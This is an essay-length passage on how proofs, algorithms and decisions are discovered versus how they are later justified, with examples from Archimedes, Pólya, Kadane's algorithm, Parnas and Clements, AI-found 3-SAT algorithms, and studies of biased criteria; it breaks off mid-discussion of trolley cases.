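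Archimedes told Eratosthenes that it is easier to find a proof when you already know something about what you are looking for. He therefore thought that Democritus, who first stated that a cone is a third of the cylinder around it, deserved a good share of the credit, although Eudoxus was the first to prove it. He also hoped others would use the mechanical method to discover theorems he had missed.

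For centuries, hardly anyone could read the letter in which Archimedes explained how he found his results. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician John Wallis suspected him of hiding his methods on purpose. It was only in 1906 that the scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg read the letter beneath the text of a prayer book, on parchment that someone had washed and reused. Heath says the Greek geometers generally cleared away "all the litter, so to speak, resulting from tentative efforts" before they published.

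Archimedes proved two theorems about the sphere in the opposite order from the one in which he found them. He first used his balancing method to find that a sphere has four times the volume of a cone whose base is the sphere's largest cross-section and whose height is its radius. He then reasoned that, just as a circle has the same area as a triangle whose base is the circumference and whose height is the radius, a sphere should have the same volume as a cone whose base is equal to the sphere's surface and whose height is the radius. It follows that the surface must be four times the largest cross-section. But in *On the Sphere and Cylinder*, as Heath points out, Archimedes proves the theorem about the surface just before the one about the volume.

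### Where the 7 comes from

Students meet the same reversal in their first course on limits. Saying that x² tends to 9 as x tends to 3 means that we can make x² as close to 9 as we like by taking x close enough, but not equal, to 3. The usual definition uses ε (epsilon) for how close x² must be to 9 and δ (delta) for how close x must be to 3. For every ε greater than 0, there must be a δ greater than 0 such that |x² − 9| < ε whenever 0 < |x − 3| < δ. The bars mean the size of a number, ignoring any minus sign.

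A textbook proof might read as follows:

> Let δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/7. Suppose that 0 < |x − 3| < δ. Then x lies between 2 and 4, so |x + 3| < 7. Therefore |x² − 9| = |x − 3| × |x + 3| < (ε/7) × 7 = ε.

Every step is correct, but a student may well wonder where the 7 came from. On scratch paper, the author would probably have started from the other end:

1. The aim is to make |x² − 9| less than ε.
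2. Since x² − 9 = (x − 3)(x + 3), this means making |x − 3| × |x + 3| less than ε.
3. We can make |x − 3| as small as we like, but |x + 3| changes with x. To limit it, keep x within 1 of 3. Then |x + 3| is less than 7.
4. So |x² − 9| is less than 7 × |x − 3|, and it is enough for |x − 3| to be less than ε/7.

The textbook proof begins with the choice of δ, which the scratch work reached last. The scratch work isn't a proof, because it starts from what we want to prove. Writing the steps in reverse order lets us check that they lead from the choice of δ to the conclusion.

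The 1 in the third step was a free choice. If the author had kept x within 2 of 3, the textbook would have had "the smaller of 2 and ε/8", and nobody could tell from either proof what the author had tried first. But the 7 can't be replaced with just any number. If we change it to 5 and take ε as 0.5, then δ is 0.1, which allows x = 3.09. Then x² is 9.5481, which is more than 0.5 away from 9. Changing the number in this way is a dependence test on the written proof, and the result would be the same if the author had copied the 7 from a friend.

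### A sequence out of nowhere

In an essay of 1949, *With, or Without, Motivation?*, the mathematician George Pólya took a harder example from his own work. He gave a proof in which a strange sequence appears without explanation, and then explained how someone might think of it. The proof, which he had published in the 1920s, is of Carleman's inequality. This says that if a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are positive numbers with a finite total, then

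a₁ + √(a₁a₂) + ∛(a₁a₂a₃) + … < e × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

where e is about 2.718. Each term on the left is a *geometric mean*, which multiplies k numbers together and takes the k-th root.

Without motivation, the proof opens by defining c_k as (k + 1)^k / k^(k−1), which gives 2, 9/2, 64/9 and so on. Nothing in the theorem suggests these numbers, but they work:

1. The first k of them multiply together to make (k + 1)^k. If we multiply each a by the matching c, the k-th geometric mean therefore becomes k + 1 times as large, and we can divide by k + 1 to correct for this.
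2. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. So the k-th term on the left is at most (a₁c₁ + … + a_kc_k) / (k(k + 1)).
3. Add these up for every k. The product a_kc_k appears in the k-th expression and all later ones, so its total share is 1/(k(k + 1)) + 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) + …. Each of these fractions is a difference, such as 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and everything cancels except 1/k.
4. The left side is therefore at most the sum of all the a_kc_k/k. Since c_k/k equals (1 + 1/k)^k, which is always less than e, the inequality follows.

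J. Michael Steele's textbook *The Cauchy Schwarz Master Class* leads the reader to the same sequence. It begins with the obvious attempt, replacing each geometric mean with the ordinary average, which fails because a₁ is then multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The two kinds of average are equal when the numbers are equal and far apart when they are very unequal, and numbers with a finite total must shrink towards zero. Steele therefore multiplies the numbers by "fudge factors", to be chosen later, to make them more equal. The calculation leaves an infinite sum for each k, and few such sums can be worked out exactly. He picks the factors that give the simplest one, which is the sum in the third step above, and they turn out to be Pólya's.

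Steele's account reads like the story of a discovery, with an attempt, a failure and a remedy, but another line of thought leads to nearly the same factors. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … only just diverges, so someone might expect numbers close to 1/k to be the hardest case. Multiplying them by k would make them nearly equal, and for large k, Pólya's c_k is roughly e times k. Someone reasoning this way would choose the factors to even out the numbers, rather than to make a sum easy, as in Steele's account. Both accounts explain the sequence well, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how anyone found it.

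Pólya was better placed than Steele to know how the proof was found, because it was his own. But he wrote the essay more than twenty years later, for readers who wanted to see the idea, not his dead ends. Without notes from the time, it seems safest to treat a motivated version as a second reconstruction, though it may be an accurate one. *The Cauchy Schwarz Master Class* is suitably cautious about a different case. It suggests that Cauchy may have discovered his best-known inequality by going from two terms to four, then eight, although he chose another proof for his 1821 textbook.

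Motivation also changes how a proof feels. G. H. Hardy thought that beautiful proofs were both unexpected and inevitable, which sounds contradictory. *Deus ex machina and the aesthetics of proof* (2010) tries to reconcile the two by comparing proofs with plays in which a god suddenly arrives to resolve the plot. Pólya's sequence seems to appear just as suddenly, but it can seem inevitable once we see what it is for. That feeling is about the finished argument, though, and Pólya may have tried other sequences first.

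### Ideas that arrive suddenly

Some mathematicians recall no steps before an important idea. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Henri Poincaré's account of discovering what he called Fuchsian functions, which repeat under certain transformations, much as a sine wave repeats when shifted. For fifteen days he had tried to prove that no such functions could exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. Ideas "rose in crowds" and collided until pairs locked together, and by morning he had established that a class of these functions did exist. Another idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it.

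Jacques Hadamard, who wrote a book about mathematical invention in 1945, reported a similar experience. A noise woke him abruptly, and he immediately saw the solution to a problem he had long been working on, using an approach he hadn't tried. Like Poincaré, he thought the mind continues to work on a problem unconsciously after a period of deliberate effort, and that the thinker must then check the result.

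These accounts are recollections, and Poincaré published his in 1908, nearly thirty years after the events. An idea that came on a bus also makes a better story if it turned out to be right, so the surviving stories may not be typical. Even if Poincaré remembered correctly, his account is good evidence only that he couldn't name any steps in his reasoning, and there may still have been some.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying at about 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and saw that these went up by equal steps. Later he noticed that repeatedly taking differences of n-th powers always ends in the same number repeated, 1 × 2 × … × n. He says the story is a reconstruction of what probably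 happened, based on the few traces left in his memory after half a century.

Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, filmed mathematicians at work instead of relying on their memories. Each mathematician worked alone at a blackboard on problems from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate exam on which the median score in most years is 0 or 1 out of 120. In 14 sessions, the researchers recorded 4,653 shifts of attention from one piece of writing or drawing on the board to another, and 27 occasions when someone voiced a sudden insight, with words such as "Oh I see!".

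The researchers then calculated how surprising each shift of attention was, given what the mathematician had recently been doing. If a shift has probability P, its *surprisal* is −log₂ P. A certain shift scores 0, one with probability 1/2 scores 1, and one with probability 1/8 scores 3. The shifts became less predictable leading up to an insight.

So something had already changed at the board before the mathematician announced the idea. This is a reason not to take "it came from nowhere" literally, but it doesn't reveal any steps of reasoning, because someone who has given up on one approach and is looking for another would also become harder to predict. The sample is small, and the researchers could count only insights that people put into words.

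People may still be good judges of when they suddenly understood something, even if they can't explain how it happened. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people about geodesics, which extend the idea of a straight line to curved surfaces. Thirty-four of them reported a eureka moment, and these reports matched what tests showed about their learning.

### Lakatos and the case for polish

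In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos complained that the usual style of mathematical writing hides the struggle behind a theorem. His main example is the formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

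Lakatos imagines a class arguing about such cases. Some students deny that the hollow cube is a proper solid, while others look for the step in the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. A textbook that begins with the final definition leaves all this out. Its readers see a list of conditions that seem as arbitrary as the 7 in ε/7, and don't know which counterexample each one is meant to exclude. Lakatos wanted mathematicians to show the failed versions that led to the final one.

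Even so, Lakatos's classroom discussion is a tidied history. He called it a rational reconstruction and put much of the real history in footnotes. If he had reproduced every letter and false start, few readers would have found the argument. He recovers the purpose of each condition, which readers can learn from an invented discussion.

Polishing a proof saves the reader time, and it can also produce a better argument than the discoverer had. Archimedes, for example, got rid of the lines with no width when he turned his discovery into a strict proof. Readers can understand Fuchsian functions without repeating the fifteen days Poincaré spent trying to prove that no such functions could exist. Lakatos is right that some definitions and conditions make no sense without the cases behind them, but an author can supply those cases in a few lines without recounting the whole search.

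### Checking a proof without knowing its source

Whether one line of a proof follows from the earlier ones doesn't depend on who wrote it, or why. Computers can now check this. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the core program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier results. To prove the theorem about x² in Lean, someone would have to supply a value for δ. The smaller of 1 and ε/7 would pass whether the author worked out the 7 or guessed it, but replacing ε/7 with ε/5 would make the proof fail.

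If an AI model found a proof of a famous conjecture and Lean accepted it, the proof would establish the conjecture no matter how the model had found it. A mathematician who had believed the conjecture on a hunch could then base her belief on the proof. Both points would hold even if a rewritten version of the model's chain of thought, like those OpenAI shows its users, misdescribed how the model found the proof.

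A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone copied the definition of a limit but forgot to require δ > 0. Choosing δ = 0 would then always work, because no x satisfies 0 < |x − 3| < 0, and Lean would accept a proof that x² tends to 50 as x tends to 3. To catch this, a person has to compare the formal definition with the intended one, but doesn't need to know how anyone found the proof.

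The source of a proof matters more when nobody has checked every line. An experienced reader may accept "it is easy to see that" from a careful author but question the same words in a student's work. When she accepts the phrase, she relies partly on the author's record until she fills in the missing steps herself.

### What a correct proof can leave out

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration about AI, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reported that it came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems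 as benchmarks.

The medallists say that after someone solves such a problem, mathematicians normally give talks, discuss the solution and simplify it, until ideally there is a textbook version that a student can follow. They think companies often announce AI solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify the new methods or credit earlier work. The ideas in these solutions "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians took them up and connected them with the rest of the subject. The medallists also worry about training, because supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and a machine that supplies the answer doesn't develop those skills.

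William Thurston had stated the same goal more briefly in 1994, when he wrote that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

This is almost the opposite of Lakatos's complaint, since the medallists want more polish. They want someone to find the ideas in a model's proof and explain them, and they don't ask for a faithful report of how the model found it.

Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. He thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding to those who value understanding mainly as a way to solve problems. He counts himself among the many who don't make understanding their first priority, and he didn't want to imply that their attitude was wrong.

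Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, objected more strongly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has kept changing, for instance when mathematicians adopted symbols and later computers. The classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry, already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will have to interpret what AI systems produce, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad.

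If mathematicians explain a proof that a model found, their explanation needn't match how the model found it. Steele's account of the fudge factors helps a reader understand Pólya's proof whether or not Pólya thought of them that way. Mathematicians could write the same kind of account for a model's proof even if nobody can follow how the model found it.

Lost practice is harder to make up for. Gowers never proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but when he later learned about difference sequences as a student, he understood them much better for having discovered them himself.

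## Algorithms and how they were designed

Anyone can run a program without knowing how its author thought of it, but whoever has to change it later will often want to know why it works the way it does. Programmers can answer with the history of the design or with a tidier argument for the result. One famous small program has been explained both ways.

### Kadane's minute

In the list −2, 1, −3, 4, −1, 2, 1, −5, 4, the largest sum of consecutive entries is 6, from the run 4, −1, 2, 1. A short program finds it in one pass by tracking the largest sum of any run ending at the current entry and the largest sum found so far. The best run ending at the current entry is either that entry alone or the best run ending at the previous entry with the current one added, so the program takes whichever has the larger sum.

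| Entry | −2 | 1 | −3 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sum ending here | −2 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Best sum so far | −2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At the fourth entry, for example, continuing the earlier run would give −2 + 4 = 2, so the program starts again from 4.

The computer scientist Jon Bentley told the history of this program in his magazine column *Programming Pearls* in 1984. In 1977 Ulf Grenander of Brown University was looking for patterns in digitised pictures and needed to find the rectangle of numbers with the largest sum. This took too long to compute, so he studied single lists to understand the problem better. His first program added up every run from scratch. That takes 165 steps for the 45 runs in the nine entries above, and about 170,000 trillion steps for a list of a million entries. He then saw that he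 could get each run's sum by adding one entry to the sum of a shorter run, which cuts the 165 steps to 45.

Grenander described the problem to Michael Shamos, who designed a faster method overnight. It splits the list in two, finds the best run in each half, and compares these with the best run that crosses the middle. Shamos and Bentley thought this was probably as fast as any method could be. A few days later, Shamos presented the problem at a seminar at Carnegie Mellon University. Jay Kadane, a statistician in the audience, designed the one-pass program within a minute.

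### The same program from its specification

In 1982 the computer scientist David Gries published a derivation of this program using *loop invariants*, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats its central step. A derivation in this style goes as follows:

1. When the program stops, a number r must equal the largest sum in the whole list of n entries.
2. Aim for something easier to keep true along the way, namely that r is the largest sum within the first k entries. This is simple to arrange when k is 1, and when k reaches n it is the answer.
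3. Now go from k to k + 1. The only new runs are those that end at the new entry, so the program needs the best of their sums. It can't get this from r.
4. Keep a second number, s, equal to the best sum of a run ending at entry k.
5. A run ending at the new entry is either that entry alone or a run ending at entry k with the new entry added. So the new s is the larger of the entry and s plus the entry, and the new r is the larger of r and the new s.

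These are the two numbers in the table, and every step has a reason. Later in the 1980s, Richard Bird derived the same program by algebra. He began with a very slow but obviously correct program that lists every run, adds each one up and picks the largest total. He then rewrote it using laws that never change the answer. The important law is max(a + c, b + c) = max(a, b) + c, which holds because adding the same number to two sums doesn't change which is larger. For example, the runs ending at the third entry have sums −2 + 1 − 3, 1 − 3 and −3. The first two both end in −3, so the larger is max(−2 + 1, 1) − 3. The program has already worked out that max(−2 + 1, 1) is 1, so it doesn't need to add those runs up again.

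Kadane's process of arrival was whatever he thought in that minute. Bentley's history records what came before it and how long it took, but not the thoughts themselves. The derivations by Gries and Bird are reconstructions, since they came years later and nobody reports that Kadane took their steps. He may have taken some of them. A quick thinker could well ask what the best run ending at a given position is, and the anecdote fits that as well as it fits a flash of insight. If a student who has never seen the program works it out from the invariants, the same derivation is her process of arrival.

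A reconstruction can also be more useful than the history to someone who has to change the program. Suppose she wants the largest product of consecutive entries instead of the largest sum, and simply replaces addition with multiplication. On the list −2, 3, −4, the program would then give 3, but the right answer is 24. Knowing that Kadane thought of the algorithm in under a minute would not help her see what went wrong, but Bird's derivation would. It relies on a law that no longer holds, because multiplying by a negative number reverses which of two numbers is larger. She can repair the program by keeping the smallest product ending at each entry as well as the largest.

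### Writing the proof with the program

Edsger Dijkstra wanted derivations to be the way programmers actually work. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, he argued that the programmer should "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand" rather than write the program first and prove it correct afterwards. A programmer who works this way can publish a derivation that is a faithful report of how she wrote the program.

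One objection is that somebody still has to think of the invariant. In the derivation above, the third step shows that the program needs more information, but it doesn't dictate what to keep. Another programmer might keep running totals of the list, starting from 0:

0, −2, −1, −4, 0, −1, 1, 2, −3, 1

The sum of any run is the difference between two of these totals, so the answer is the largest rise from an earlier total to a later one. Here that is from −4 to 2, which is 6. A program can find this in one pass by storing the lowest total so far. Shamos's slower method can also be derived strictly from the same specification, so strict reasoning alone gave no reason to prefer Kadane's.

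Dijkstra's defenders can reply that the third step supplies most of the solution, because it states exactly what is missing, and the fourth step simply keeps that number. This is a good reply for such a small problem, but Shamos and Bentley understood the specification completely and still thought the slower method was probably the best possible. The programmer may choose the invariant by hunch, as with the difference of squares that factorised 8051, even though the program's correctness depends on it.

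### Why real projects don't follow a derivation

Most software is much larger than this program, and nobody hands its designers a specification that fits in a sentence. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A rational design process*, subtitled "How and why to fake it", argued that designers will never derive a real system from its requirements as a published proof derives a theorem from axioms. They gave seven reasons:

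1. The people who commission a system don't know exactly what they want, and can't tell the designers everything they do know.
2. Many facts emerge only while the programmers are building it. Some of these spoil the design, and the designers then backtrack in whatever way saves the most work.
3. Even with all the facts, people can't keep so many details in mind. They make mistakes until they have divided the problem into manageable parts.
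4. The outside world changes during the project and overturns earlier decisions.
5. People make errors even after they have divided up the problem.
6. Designers bring favourite ideas with them from earlier projects or classes, and sometimes take on a project to try one out.
7. To save money, they reuse software written for something else, which is good enough but not what they would have designed for this job.

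The first two and the fourth would affect even a designer who never made a mistake, because she doesn't have the premises when she starts. The sixth is closer to rationalization, since a designer who wants to try an idea may look for requirements that favour it.

Parnas and Clements were just as sceptical about small examples. They called the program developments in textbooks and papers "unreal", because each author revises the account until it shows "what he wishes he had done, not what actually did happen". They are probably right about many published derivations, but this can't be true of every student who follows Dijkstra's advice on a short exercise.

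Parnas and Clements drew on experience and didn't measure anything. Raymonde Guindon asked experienced software designers to think aloud as they designed a system to control the lifts in a building, and reported the results in *Designing the Design Process* (1990). A *top-down* designer would settle the overall structure first, then divide it into parts, then work out the details. Guindon's designers kept departing from this order. While considering the general structure, they would imagine some passengers waiting for a lift, notice a requirement that the problem statement hadn't mentioned, and go straight to a detailed solution for that part.

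Guindon argued that departing from top-down design wasn't a bad habit, because the problem is poorly defined early in a project and trying out a partial solution is one way to find out what the requirements are. She thought top-down design was a special case for designers who already know the right way to divide up the problem. Her evidence comes from a few people working alone for a short time on one problem, so it can't show how often large teams work this way. But the designers spoke as they worked, so their words are better evidence of the order of their ideas than a design document written at the end of a project would be.

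### Writing the documents anyway

Parnas and Clements concluded that designers should follow the ideal process as closely as they can, then produce the documents it would have produced. They argued that the ideal helps a team facing an enormous job decide what to do next, and that looking for the facts early saves some backtracking even if the team can't find them all. They added that a standard process makes it easier to move people between projects, compare a project's progress with a plan, and have outsiders review the project.

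The documents each have their own job:

| Document | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements document | The behaviour that users need, with its timing and accuracy, likely changes, and what to do when something goes wrong | Users can check it, testers can plan from it, and programmers don't settle requirements by accident |
| Module guide | The parts of the system, called modules, and the design decisions that belong to each | A newcomer can find which modules a problem or change affects |
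| Interface specifications | What each module offers the others, and no more | Programmers can work on separate modules independently |
| Uses hierarchy | Which programs need which others to work correctly | The team can deliver a working part of the system first |
| Module design documents | How each module works inside, with an argument that it meets its specification | Reviewers can check the design before coding, and later programmers can see its purpose |

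The designers try to write the design documents in order. If a fact is missing, they note the gap where it belongs and continue, assuming that part of the design will change. When they find an error, they correct the document and everything that follows from it. After a later change, they rewrite the affected documents as though they had planned it from the start.

Parnas and Clements compared this with the way mathematicians polish their proofs. People who read software documents want to understand the program, and don't need to know how its designers arrived at it. They also criticised documents that put each fact wherever the author happened to think of it, because nobody else can find it. Their main evidence was a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and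 programmers used it to decide what they could change. This one success, from a project where Parnas helped write the document, shows that a well-organised document can stay useful. But there was no comparison project that kept an honest history instead.

### Is it deception?

The best defence of these "fake" documents against the charge that they mislead people is that they describe the way the system is. A module guide consists mostly of such description, and a statement such as "this module handles the sensor, so a new sensor will affect only this module" is true or false whatever order the designers worked in. In an earlier version of the paper, Parnas and Clements said openly that the documents showed "the way we wish they had happened and the way things are".

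A justification that differs from the original reasoning is harder to defend when a document explains a decision. Suppose a team used an old database because they already had a licence for it, and later found that it was also the fastest. The document can accurately list speed as an advantage, but it would be false to say that the team chose the database for its speed. A later programmer who believes this and finds something faster may replace the database without knowing about the licence.

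The same earlier version contains a rule for such cases. Parnas and Clements had often come across a number in an equation that nobody could derive, and were told it was there "because it works". The designer could start a research project to find out why or get on with the job, and the people paying for the work usually preferred the second. Parnas and Clements promised that when they made such a decision themselves, they would record the honest reason so that later programmers would not imagine a deep one. They dropped this passage from the later text, along with the remark about wishing. That is a pity, because the promise answers much of the charge of deception by showing that a document can leave out the false starts without inventing a reason for a choice.

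Someone investigating a failure may also need the history that the rewritten documents remove. If a lift controller injures a passenger, it matters whether the designers knew about the danger before they delivered the controller. If they later revised the requirements document so that it looked original, investigators would draw the wrong conclusion from it unless the designers had kept the dated versions.

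Parnas and Clements departed from the ideal documents in one way, by recording every alternative they had considered and rejected, with their reasons for both. In the earlier version of their paper, they said that this included decisions from previous versions of a document. A decision that the team had reversed would therefore still appear, but as a rejected alternative rather than as the original plan.

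The program for the largest sum shows why this matters. Suppose a shop uses it to find the best run of days from a list of daily profits and losses. Bentley's published version allows a run with no entries, whose sum is 0, while the version in the table above requires at least one entry. For losses of −3, −1 and −2, Bentley's version gives 0 and the table's version gives −1. The shop's programmer tried Bentley's version first but rejected it because the report had to name an actual day. If she doesn't write this down, her successor may switch to Bentley's version because it is a little simpler. His tests won't detect the problem if every test list contains a profitable day.

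The final program is correct for the shop, and a derivation from the right specification would prove it. But the derivation wouldn't show the successor that someone had already tried and rejected his improvement. He might work out the problem by reading the words "at least one entry" carefully, but he wouldn't need to if there were a sentence about the rejected version.

Recording reasons when a decision is made also makes them more reliable. Under Parnas and Clements's rules, a design decision doesn't count until it is documented. A designer who has to write down her reason before going ahead may find she has none, and choose differently. The written reason is then part of how she decided. If she writes it six months later, she is more likely to be guessing at what her reason was.

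### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately designed algorithms that computer scientists had widely expected to be impossible. Both algorithms concern 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each with three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, which is more than a million trillion trillion for 100 variables.

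Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. ETH states that for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. If ETH were true, a better algorithm might lower c but could never bring it to zero. OpenAI's algorithm replaces c with a quantity on the order of (log log n)/√(log n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. Lean accepted a proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

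Researchers had used ETH as a premise in many arguments that other problems are hard. Those conclusions may still be true even though ETH has been refuted, as noted in the post on Computational Complexity. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. They proved that it is equivalent to a weaker form of ETH, which rules out only algorithms that take time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for some fixed ε above 0. They also proved that researchers can still use it to show that other problems are hard. A researcher who believed one of the earlier conclusions only because of ETH now needs such a replacement, but one who believed it because decades of attempts to find a faster algorithm had failed may be about as confident as before.

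The new algorithms are no use in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that even the faster version tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. This threshold isn't in OpenAI's paper, but anyone can calculate it from the published algorithm without knowing how the model found that algorithm.

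*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) helps explain why the gain comes so late. The algorithm works in levels, each of which reduces the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of nodes in the network it works on. Five squarings turn two nodes into more than four billion, so even a huge formula allows only a few reductions.

Anthropic says in the provenance statement for *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The model produced 14 million tokens (pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation for the paper. The paper's page is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

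The provenance statement is unusually precise about the date and the amount of text, but less informative about the idea. It omits what the model tried and gave up, and what led it to the construction. Bentley's story of Kadane has the same gap, though it at least includes the slower methods that came first. Because people and the model revised the presentation afterwards, the paper's order of argument isn't good evidence of the order in which the model worked it out.

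OpenAI dated its preprint October 17 and revised it on October 25, according to the references in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026). The next day it announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For this result, the experts were Ryan Williams and the two researchers who had proposed the refuted hypothesis, Impagliazzo and Paturi.

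By October 28, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted another proof that ETH is false. Both aimed for simplicity and accepted weaker bounds, and Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post on Computational Complexity, advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. A reader who follows it can believe the result on the basis of an argument that neither company's model gave. Gries and Bird similarly gave their own derivations of Kadane's program, but years after he wrote it.

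A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they called elementary and self-contained. In a statement quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they say that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, and that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs. So they may find it hard to remember whether an idea first came from them or from ChatGPT, but unlike Kadane, they could check if they kept the conversations.

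## Reasons chosen to fit a judgement

Nobody can check whether a town chose the right police chief the way they can check a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Years on the street and a law degree both count in an applicant's favour, and no rule fixes how much weight each should have. A mayor who already prefers one applicant can therefore decide that the job needs whatever he has. Everything she says about him may be true, but she will have chosen the standard because she preferred him.

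### Criteria for a police chief

Uhlmann and Cohen looked for this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked people to assess a male or female applicant for police chief, who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same record, but changed their view of what the job required, treating a strength as more important when the man had it. In another experiment, about a professor of women's studies, participants shifted their criteria in the female applicant's favour. People who shifted their criteria in the man's favour also tended to consider themselves more objective.

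In a further experiment, participants who had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not discriminate. Fixing the criteria in advance changed the choice, so they probably weren't just a story people told after choosing. The preference altered the criteria, which then helped to decide the result, much as the emerging verdict shifted people's assessments of the arguments in Holyoak and Simon's libel case. Someone who said she chose the man for his education could be right, but still leave out why education had come to matter so much to her.

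The original samples were small, and the findings have not replicated. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann himself) repeated the main parts of the work with 3,251 US adults. Each participant played the mayor of a town with soaring crime and a corrupt police department, and read about an applicant for police chief named either Karen or Brian Rosno. The applicant was either a streetwise officer who had made numerous arrests and got on well with colleagues, or an educated one who had a law degree and spoke well in public. Participants rated the applicant's qualities, then how important each quality was for a police chief, and then whether the town should hire the applicant.

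The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Men slightly preferred the woman, by about 0.13 of a standard deviation, and women had no consistent preference. Participants who thought of themselves as very objective tended to choose criteria that favoured the woman. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had predicted that men would discriminate against the female applicant.

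Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the studies. Participants who had taken part in similar research were also more likely to favour the woman, so some may have guessed the purpose and tried not to look sexist. The 2005 experiments could therefore have been right about their own participants, but they can't support a general claim that evaluators bend their criteria towards men. The result for participants who described themselves as objective fits the wider idea that people choose criteria to suit whomever they prefer, though it is only one of many comparisons the team made.

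### Judging a method by its result

Better evidence comes from a study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. He told 1,514 adults about two studies comparing day care with care at home. One had assigned children at random, the other had used statistical matching, and they favoured different kinds of care. People tended to think better of whichever method had supported what they already believed. The effect disappeared when Ebersole asked some participants which method was more valid before they knew the results.

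An earlier, smaller experiment had suggested that hopes matter more than beliefs. It studied people who thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care, and so presumably hoped to learn that day care was just as good. They favoured the method that supported day care. In Ebersole's much larger sample, people in this position instead favoured the method that supported their belief in home care.

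Someone with good grounds for thinking that home care is better can reasonably, and without bias, place less trust in a study that finds otherwise, because that study is more likely to contain a mistake. But she would be counting the same grounds twice if she then cited the study's poor method as a further reason for her view, since she judged the method to be poor partly because she held that view.

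People can choose reasons to fit a judgement without feeling that they are cheating. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, describes research in which people faced with a welcome claim ask "Can I believe this?", and people faced with an unwelcome one ask "Must I believe this?". Those asking the first question stop looking when they find some support, while those asking the second keep looking and are more likely to find a flaw. Both may accurately report what they found. D'Cruz himself takes the harsher view that rationalizers know the considerations they cite don't settle the matter, and are pretending to be persuaded by them.

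### Principles that follow the cases

Moral philosophers might seem less likely to choose reasons to fit a judgement, because they state general principles and apply them to cases. In two cases especially familiar to them, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you act. In *Switch*, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Many people would divert the boxcar, but most think it wrong to push the man. The Doctrine of the Double Effect offers a justification for this difference, holding that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The man's body stops the boxcar, whereas the death on the side track does nothing to save the five.

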